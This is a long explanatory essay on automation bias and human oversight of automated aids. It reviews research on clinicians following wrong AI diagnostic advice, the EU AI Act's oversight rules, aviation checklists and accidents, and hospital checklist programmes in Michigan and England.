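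Most workplaces rely on accountability to reduce over-reliance, reasoning that workers who answer for the result should check the advice. But making pilots accountable did not help in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, perhaps because professional pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. A person may also sincerely accept responsibility for an outcome and still not notice the event they should have checked.

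### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The article does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates do not depend on technical standards being completed. A system already on the market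 by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though separate provisions apply to public authorities.

In the crew and spacecraft experiments, awareness alone gave only modest protection, especially against omission errors. Staged failures helped more, and a company could include them in the training of its overseers. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the amendments, organisations must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Organisations that use high-risk systems must still make sure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

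Article 14, as adopted in 2024, also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from certain remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. In the crew experiment, two people at one screen did no better than one, so the rule's benefit will depend on whether the second person examines the match afresh or just looks at the first person's answer.

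## How far do doctors follow wrong advice from AI?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers. Doctors have years of training, and hospitals gave them computer advice long before language models existed. If expertise protects people against automation bias, it should protect doctors.

### Older decision-support software

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the research on automation bias in 2012, when medical decision aids were mostly programs that suggested diagnoses, checked prescriptions or marked suspicious spots on scans. Estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong advice from such software vary a lot. One study, cited in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, found that clinicians gave up their own correct decision for the software's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases. Another, cited in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on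 language models in infectious disease medicine, found that clinicians accepted false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, a quarter of the time. In 10 per cent of cases this led to unnecessary drugs.

The smaller figure, 6 per cent, is better evidence of automation bias because those clinicians had already reached the right answer, so the advice must have changed their minds. Some of the clinicians who accepted a false heart diagnosis might have misread the trace even without the advice.

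Doctors made omission errors too. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal paper, specialists reading mammograms with older software overlooked abnormalities that the software had not marked. When an image was ambiguous, they took the missing mark as a reason not to call the patient back. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports that attempts to reduce the bias had little success, and that some people followed wrong advice even after opening the information that disproved it, as a few of Bahner's engineering students did.

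### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Images rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
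|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. On the 12 images with wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists rated an average of only two or three correctly, and the most experienced five or six. That works out at about 62 per cent correct across all 40 images for the least experienced group and 71 per cent for the most experienced. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. So the least experienced radiologists did worse than the aid they were supposed to check, and the most experienced did only slightly better, much like the students in Skitka's flight task.

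The gap between the two columns probably exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. Correct suggestions must have raised some of the scores in the first column, so a wrong suggestion probably lowers scores by less than the gap when compared with no suggestion. The effect in practice could be larger or smaller, because the aid was wrong on 30 per cent of the 40 images, far too often for clinical use, and no patient was waiting for the result.

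A later experiment tracked radiologists' eyes while they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at these cases less often and for less time, which supports Skitka's suggestion that people make omission errors because they fail to look. Part of the fall would have happened even without the AI's influence if the cancers it missed were also the hardest to see.

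### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's mistakes come with fluent reasoning, which might make them more persuasive than a bare rating. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

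Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources, and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the diagnostic reasoning.

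Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because only half of the second group's cases contained any. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the three cases without errors, they diagnosed roughly 62 per cent of the other three correctly. So they still avoided most of the errors, perhaps partly because some of them never saw any. Only about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

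The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14 points are the difference between getting wrong advice and getting right advice. But since the researchers wrote the errors, the result depends little on how good GPT-4o was.

Dratsch has proposed showing doctors how probable each AI output is, according to RSNA, a radiology society. Qazi and colleagues tried something similar in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The trial had 72 AI-trained physicians and used a newer ChatGPT model, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, averaged from the ratings of three language models of different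 families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from other models, and there was no particular reason to expect those models to make the errors that the researchers had planted. But they could make some of the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

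### Gains and losses side by side

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors working with and without AI suggestions, which the mammogram experiment and the trial in Pakistan did not do. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses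 and further questions to ask. In the rest, the doctors could not see its suggestions. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

With the assistant, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6 per cent of consultations, against 62.3 per cent without it. These figures are adjusted for differences between doctors and cases. The consultations took about 11 per cent longer. The raw counts show how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion:

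| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched it when it was right | 82% (73 of 89) | 64% (47 of 73) |
| Matched it when it was wrong | 57% (29 of 51) | 40% (19 of 47) |

Doctors who could not see the wrong suggestion made the same mistake 40 per cent of the time, 17 percentage points below the rate among doctors who saw it. Counting every match with a wrong suggestion as automation bias would therefore overstate the bias about threefold. The 17-point difference could also be due to chance, since the sample was small.

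The counts also suggest that seeing a wrong suggestion made doctors less likely to reach the right diagnosis, an effect the matches don't capture. Subtracting the matches with right suggestions from all correct first diagnoses leaves six correct answers in the 51 consultations with a visible wrong suggestion, and 14 in the 47 with a hidden one. Doctors still did better overall with the assistant, although its suggestions were wrong in 38 per cent of consultations. But the comparison favoured the assistant, because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

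### Does the format of the explanation matter?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether a better explanation could keep the gains from correct AI advice and reduce the losses from wrong advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw one of three versions of GPT-4's advice, which was sometimes wrong.

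| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation attached to the wrong diagnosis was correct. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed wrong advice most often, even though the list looks most like ordinary medical practice, in which doctors weigh several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The list may make its first item look as if someone had already weighed it against the others.

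Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist something to check against the scan, which fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference to GPT-4's answers. Some of the 12 points therefore probably came from better answers rather than better explanations.

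### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI routinely?

Bainbridge warned that people who rely on automation lose the skill they need when it fails. Researchers have looked for this loss of skill in colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge their work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, software that highlights possible growths during the examination raised this rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

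Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once they had it, the centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date. In the three months before its introduction, 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done with the AI off. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

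However, the centres also became busier during the same months. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect how much they find.

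Another of the study's figures adds to the doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced. If the software helps and only unaided skill had declined, this rate should have risen. Busier schedules or different patients may have lowered the rates both with and without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit because the doctors in those trials' comparison groups had already come to depend on it. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

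Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, accept the drop but argue that it is not necessarily harmful. Doctors who can count on the software may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, the danger arises only if hospitals don't preserve unaided skills, which they could do by scheduling regular practice with the AI off, for instance. Budzyń and colleagues replied in the same journal and described their work as hypothesis-generating.

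A larger, prospective study has since found no significant loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for patients and other factors, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

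This trial isn't decisive either. Its doctors all went through the phases in the same order, its results don't rule out a modest loss among experienced doctors, and it did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. Still, the Polish study is weak evidence that doctors lose skill quickly, and the Norwegian one makes a large effect less likely.

### What experience changes

The Norwegian trial also fits a pattern in who benefits from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians, from those just past residency to consultant haematologists, each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw a language model's ten suggestions, and then its reasoning. The advice significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the model's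 list lacked the correct diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve or did worse, even though they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

The Madrid family doctors who did worst without the assistant gained about 35 points from it, while the best showed no measurable gain. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues treat these results as exploratory. They ranked doctors and cases by unaided results, so a doctor who was merely unlucky without the assistant would count as weak and then seem to improve with it.

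Experience also reduces the harm from wrong advice. When the suggested BI-RADS rating was too high, inexperienced radiologists shifted towards it more than three times as far as very experienced ones (4.0 against 1.2 on Dratsch and colleagues' measure). The very experienced group still misjudged more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. The study divided 27 radiologists among three groups, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

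Experts probably resist wrong advice better because they can compare it with their own judgement. A hospital that asks junior doctors to check an AI's output may therefore gain the most from its correct advice but be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

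## How well do checklists work in aviation?

Aviation is the standard example of an industry that checklists made safer. The usual story begins with the crash of a prototype bomber in 1935, but popular versions simplify the historical record.

### The Model 299

On 30 October 1935, Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17, took off from Wright Field in Ohio during an Army Air Corps competition. It climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries. The co-pilot, Lieutenant Donald Putt, survived.

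The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* reproduces the findings of the investigating board, which blamed a built-in lock for the rudder and elevator. The board concluded that the lock had held the elevator, the hinged tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, slightly raised. This made little difference on the runway, but in the air it forced the nose up harder as the speed increased. When the pilot pushed the control column forward, only the small tabs on the elevator's edge moved, and they pushed the nose up further. The board thought a pilot was unlikely to discover the problem before it was too late.

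The board left three possibilities open: nobody tried to release the lock, the pilot pressed the handle only part of the way, or he pressed it fully and the mechanism failed to withdraw the pin. The board had no evidence that the mechanism had ever malfunctioned, but it was unwilling to rule this out because of the design. Popular versions say instead that Hill forgot to release the lock and that the board called it pilot error.

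The most likely explanation is still that the crew forgot to unlock the controls. Samuel's *30 Oct 1935* relays Putt's recollection that neither he nor Hill had unlocked them. Putt also said that they had moved the controls before take-off, which should have revealed the lock, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) concludes that they apparently made no such check.

The Air Corps gave the main contract to Douglas but ordered 13 of Boeing's bombers anyway. Critics argued that the aircraft was too big to handle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Corps decided that the real limit was human memory, and its staff wrote checklists for take-off, flight, and before and after landing.

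Aviation had checklists before these. In 1911 an American army officer, Benjamin Foulois, ordered the pilot and the mechanic each to inspect the aircraft independently before every flight. A British squadron had a list of engine and cockpit checks for the Bristol Fighter in 1918, and American military airfields had 33 safety rules in 1919. The crash made checklists standard practice, though not everywhere at once. In 1937 the Royal Air Force still required its pilots to learn their checks by heart.

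Whether a checklist would have saved the Model 299 depends on what it required the pilot to check. "Controls unlocked" would have caught a forgotten handle. But if the pin had jammed, a pilot who had pressed the handle could have truthfully confirmed that item and still crashed. An item that required him to move the column while someone watched the elevator would have covered all three of the board's possibilities, because it checks that the elevator moves, not just that he pressed the handle.

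### Running a checklist

Airline pilots now run most of their routine checklists by the challenge-response method. They first do the set-up from memory, working across the panels in a fixed order called a flow. The monitoring pilot, who is not flying, then reads out the checklist and the flying pilot answers. For example, the answer to "landing gear" is "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels are locked in place. The monitoring pilot announces when the checklist is complete.

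Degani and Wiener, who rode with airline crews for their 1990 field study, saw many departures from this routine. Some pilots read out several items in one breath. Some skipped the flow and used the checklist as a do-list, so they never checked items that were only in the flow. Others confirmed a wrong setting, failed to check what their colleague had set, or left a list unfinished after an interruption.

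Based on these failures, they recommend that airlines split long checklists into shorter ones and put the most critical items near the top, because an interruption is more likely to cut off the end. The items should follow the layout of the panels, so that pilots' eyes and hands move naturally from one to the next. Pilots should also answer with the actual value, such as the flap angle, since it is easy to say "set" without looking.

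A longer checklist is not necessarily safer. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, describe an airline checklist that repeated almost everything in the flow before it. They suspect pilots found it simpler to skip the flow and work from the list, and so went over the controls once instead of twice.

Interruptions disrupt checklists by interfering with pilots' memory. AeroSafety World (2008) explains that finishing one item reminds the pilot of the next, and that starting the list also requires a reminder, such as a spoken command or the sight of the runway. An interruption can hide that reminder or leave the pilot with a false memory of having finished. A paper checklist does not correct this, because someone has to remember to pick it up.

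### Take-offs without flaps

In three crashes, checklists failed on the flaps item in different ways. The crew of Northwest 255 at Detroit in 1987 ran the After Start checklist, then had trouble with directions and radio communication on the way to the runway. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) reports that they skipped the Taxi checklist and went on to the Before Takeoff checklist. Only the Taxi checklist included the flaps. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground.

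On Delta 1141 at Dallas–Fort Worth in 1988, the crew did run the checklist. The flight engineer called out the flaps and the first officer answered with the correct setting, but the flaps were not extended. Fourteen of the 108 people on board died. At Madrid in August 2008, the captain of a Spanair jet interrupted the checklist just before the flaps item to have the co-pilot request permission to taxi. Shortly before take-off, the co-pilot recited the flap setting without noticing that the flaps were set wrongly, and 154 people died. In all three accidents, the take-off warning that should have alerted the crew also failed to sound.

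Pilots can miss items other than flaps this way. In August 2005, maintenance staff apparently left the cabin pressure control of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 on manual. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight routine, the Before Start checklist and the After Takeoff checklist. They then mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm, kept climbing and passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died.

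The last two checklists gave the Helios crew two more chances to catch the error, but the same pilots were checking the same panel and still expected it to look normal. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes how easily a pilot can miss an error this way. The pilot scans the familiar switches, glances at the air panel, hears "Pressurization?" and replies "Set".

### What happens on ordinary flights

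Accident reports can't show how often pilots make these mistakes and still land safely. So for the 2010 NASA study, Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the spare cockpit seat and noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small.

| Type of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft and setting up its systems | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
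| Using checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Total | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

Most checklist deviations were of three kinds. In 48 cases, pilots used the checklist as a do-list instead of completing the flow first. In 43, they answered without looking or before looking, or confirmed a setting that was wrong. In 42, they left out all or part of an item, used the wrong wording or never announced that the checklist was complete. In the remaining 61, they started the checklist at a bad moment, recited it from memory or forgot to start it.

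Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations for why pilots answer checklist items without checking them properly, which they call plausible but somewhat speculative. The pilot may remember setting the switch a minute ago, or may be remembering the same switch on an earlier flight, since hundreds of near-identical memories are easy to confuse. A pilot can also look straight at a wrong setting and see the usual one. The spoken answer can become so automatic that the pilot gives it before looking. Careless checking nearly always ends well because the setting was right anyway, so pilots get no feedback that their habits are slipping. The phantom memories in Mosier's false engine-fire study may have a similar source.

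Some crews had found ways around this. One first officer pointed at each switch on the overhead panel while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to it. Another did not change the flight computer's settings until the captain had visibly checked the screen.

Dismukes and Berman call the 18 per cent figure disquieting, but it is the share of all deviations that someone corrected, not the catch rate of checklists. Many of those deviations were trivial or impossible to correct afterwards. For example, pilots missed the required call of "1,000 feet to go" before levelling off about a third of the time, often because a chime sounded first. An earlier study of airline flights found that crews caught 36 per cent of errors, and one in a simulator found 63 per cent, probably in part because the observers ignored small errors.

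A better estimate comes from the 62 cases in which pilots set a system or control wrongly, the kind of error that checklists exist to catch. Crews corrected 32 of them, about half. That figure is also flawed, because it combines errors that a checklist caught with errors that a pilot simply noticed, and some of the 62 items were not on any checklist. Crews missed some wrong settings twice, once in the flow and again on the checklist. In another case, the Approach checklist revealed that a captain had forgotten to tune the navigation radio for landing.

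Pilots still did most things correctly. One of the airlines had 197 items on its ten checklists, so three deviations per flight was a small fraction of what the crews had to do. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent of the deviations had no visible consequence, usually because the automation or another safeguard worked. About 9 per cent left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly.

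All these numbers depend on one observer. Berman used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at an item, and he noticed more deviations on the aircraft he knew best. The pilots also knew he was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

### Electronic checklists

In the 1980s, Boeing began developing an on-screen cockpit checklist, partly because accident research had shown how often paper lists failed. In the 777's version, sensors check many of the switches, and an item for one of these switches turns green only when the switch is in the right position. A box marks the current item and stops at any the crew has skipped. The screen also displays the next list in the normal sequence, so with this system the Northwest crew would have seen the Taxi checklist, with its flaps item incomplete, when they asked for the Before Takeoff checklist.

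Boorman, who worked at Boeing, estimated how many accidents electronic checklists would have prevented. The study covered jets with two-person cockpits and at least 100 seats, or cargo aircraft of similar size, from late 1978 to 2001. Boorman and a colleague picked 81 accidents in which a checklist error seemed possible. For each, they estimated the probability that such an error had occurred and the probability that, if so, an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities. For example, if an error was 50 per cent likely and the checklist was 80 per cent likely to have helped, the accident would count as 0.4. They then added up the results for each of three designs.

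| Design | Accidents prevented (estimate, of 81) |
|---|---|
| Screen only, without sensors or links to the aircraft's alerts | 8.3 |
| The 777's system | 15.2 |
| The 777's system plus an alarm for unfinished take-off or landing lists | 19.5 |

The 777's system would therefore have prevented about a fifth of these 81 accidents. That share doesn't apply to all accidents, because Boorman chose the 81 for their possible checklist errors. Two Boeing employees estimated the probabilities, and Boorman acknowledges that they were not unbiased and that nobody had tested their estimates by experiment. The method also favours the new system, because it counts past accidents that the system might have prevented but not new ones that it might cause.

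An earlier NASA simulator experiment suggested what such an accident might look like. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. Both electronic lists sensed whether an item was complete, but one required the pilots to confirm each item by hand, while the other marked it done automatically. Twelve airline crews flew a routine trip of four short flights.

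*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which crews had to decide whether to shut down an engine. According to later accounts by Mosier and Skitka, the electronic checklist recommended shutting down engine 1, which was supposedly on fire. The engine instruments showed that engine 1 was recovering and that engine 2 had more serious damage, so shutting down engine 1 meant relying on the worse engine. Seventy-five per cent of crews with the automatic checklist shut down engine 1, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper.

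With 12 crews and three kinds of checklist, those percentages probably represent three of four crews and one of four. If the checklists made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The result is very weak evidence on its own, though it fits the later research on automation bias, including the 1998 study in which pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message.

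Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist becomes more automatic or when they perform the steps from memory. Pilots who rely on a green checklist line don't need to look at the switch, which is fine as long as the sensor is right and covers everything that matters. Requiring pilots to confirm each item keeps them involved, but they can also confirm an item without looking.

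The literature review *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* likewise finds that electronic checklists improve somewhat on paper ones but introduce new kinds of error. Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues also report, in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, that human errors persist with the current Boeing and Airbus systems. They propose letting the automation work through the checklist when something goes wrong in flight. This would remove many of the slips that worried Boorman, but it would leave pilots with monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people do badly.

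### Crew resource management

Challenge-response also depends on the second pilot's willingness to object. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was busy with a landing gear problem, and ten people died in the crash. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not insisted that he act. Such accidents led airlines to introduce crew resource management, which trains captains to invite challenges, junior pilots to make them, and whole crews to divide work and check one another.

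Rank still mattered decades later on the flights that Berman watched. Captains corrected 27.9 per cent of the deviations made while the first officer was flying, compared with 12.1 per cent corrected by first officers while the captain was flying. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer problems or mentioned fewer. Simulator studies suggest that reluctance to speak up explains at least part of the difference. In them, captains tended to give commands and first officers to hint, and first officers were less likely to object when the captain would lose face.

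Pilots also have sensible reasons to stay silent. In the simulator studies, the reason they gave most often was that the deviation was too minor to matter. A colleague who objects to every late call also soon becomes tiresome. But a pilot can't always tell in advance which deviations matter. Eleven of Berman's 60 flights approached the runway at the wrong speed, height or settings at some stage. Nine were still outside the airline's limits at the point where the rules required the crew to abandon the landing. One crew abandoned it, and the other eight landed.

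Crews flying together for the first time made about 22 deviations per flight, compared with 14 for crews who had flown together before. The difference was only marginally significant, and the first group included just eight flights, but accident research suggests a similar pattern. Familiarity may therefore provide some of the benefits expected from training. Dismukes and Berman worried that crew resource management had become a formality at airlines under pressure to cut costs.

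The most quoted statistic in favour of monitoring and speaking up comes from a 1994 NTSB study, which found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of major airline accidents that investigators had attributed to the crew over 12 years. This alone shows little about what caused the accidents. The ordinary flights in Berman's study averaged 6.5 monitoring deviations each, so an investigator looking for one would probably find it on almost any flight. A fair comparison would apply the same standard to flights with and without accidents.

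### How much credit do checklists deserve?

Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the Model 299 crash "almost unquestionably has saved thousands of lives" because it led to checklists. That may be true, but the magazine gives no calculation. Since 1935, jet engines have replaced much less reliable piston engines, airliners have gained weather radar and ground-proximity warnings, pilots have begun practising emergencies in simulators, and confidential reporting has let airlines learn from near misses. Many of these changes spread in the same decades as checklists, and each would have made flying safer without them.

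Boorman's figures estimate how much a better checklist would improve on the paper one, so they don't measure how well checklists work overall. Nobody has made a similar estimate of how many more accidents there would have been with no checklist at all. The NASA flights provide direct evidence that checklists catch some errors. They also show that most uncaught errors do no harm, because something else in the aircraft or on the ground makes up for them.

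Checklists could have a large benefit that is almost impossible to detect. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, so a safeguard that prevented one crash in ten million flights would prevent about three crashes a year, but an observer could watch 60 flights, or even 60,000, without learning whether it worked. Comparing airlines would require some that didn't use checklists, and checklists became universal before anyone thought to measure their effect. Hospitals adopted surgical checklists much later, and researchers often counted deaths and complications before and after.

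## Did checklists save lives in medicine?

Two before-and-after studies made checklists famous in medicine, one about infections in intensive care and the other about surgery. Both reported large improvements, and hospitals in many countries soon adopted similar lists. Researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement the lists caused.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

Many intensive-care patients have a central line, a thin tube that ends in a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can get into the blood through it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, put deaths from these infections at up to 28,000 a year in American intensive care units. They reported on a project to prevent the infections in 103 units, most of them in Michigan.

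The project's checklist covered five practices that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended: washing hands, using full sterile barriers such as gowns and drapes, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin if possible, and removing lines that the patient no longer needs.

The list was only one of many changes. Each unit put together a cart with all the supplies for inserting a line. If a doctor left out a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency, which in practice gave nurses the authority to stop a doctor. Teams discussed on their daily rounds which lines could come out. They received their unit's infection counts every month and its infection rates every quarter. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, asking them to stock chlorhexidine. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals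 had included it in their central-line kits before the letter, and six weeks after it 56 had it in stock. The units also introduced a daily goals sheet, a programme to improve safety culture and measures against pneumonia.

Before the project, the units averaged 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Sixteen to 18 months after adopting the changes, they averaged 1.4, a fall of 82 per cent. However, a few units with very high rates had pulled up the first average, and the median unit started at 2.7. The estimated reduction was 66 per cent in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals. The median fell to zero, but this doesn't show that infections had almost stopped, because a typical unit had around 500 catheter-days in three months and would expect less than one infection in that time even at a rate of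 1.4.

Hospital specialists independent of the unit staff counted the infections, which makes biased counting less likely. However, Pronovost and colleagues had no comparison group, and 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they had started the intervention immediately. The reduction in infections was at least as large among units with complete data. The researchers did not check how often staff followed the five practices and could not separate the effect of the checklist from that of the cart, the letter or the feedback.

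Later studies with comparison groups suggest that the project helped. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) summarises two of them. In one, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 of the participating hospitals than in 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. In the other, a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that adopted the programme reduced infections faster than the general trend. The evidence that the programme prevented infections is therefore stronger than the evidence that it saved lives.

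### Matching Michigan

In 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency, a British government body, started a similar programme called Matching Michigan in more than 200 English intensive care units. The units joined in four groups, so researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting.

The infection rate fell by 60 per cent, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group of adult units at the start to 1.48 across all adult units by the end. The programme may not have caused this fall, because each new group started at about the rate that the previous group had reached after joining. Infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same pace. A before-and-after study without these comparisons would have attributed the whole fall to the programme. The size of the fall is also uncertain. *Bloodstream Infections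 in Critical Care Units in England*, a 2025 paper on the surveillance system that followed, reports that units varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections.

This result doesn't count against the five practices. England's health department had promoted nearly the same ones since 2007, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues saw staff using them in all 19 units they visited, including two that had not joined the programme. Units could therefore improve while they waited to join. The English data don't show that the programme added anything to improvements already under way.

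Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing these units and interviewed 98 staff. Staff at one of the 17 participating units said the programme had transformed their care, and staff at five said it had strengthened what they were already doing. Staff at the other 11 attributed little to it, and at one of these, someone had retitled the programme's file "Exceeding Michigan". These are the staff's own judgements, so they don't show which units reduced infections most. Julian Bion, a co-author, had helped lead the programme and had little reason to play down its success.

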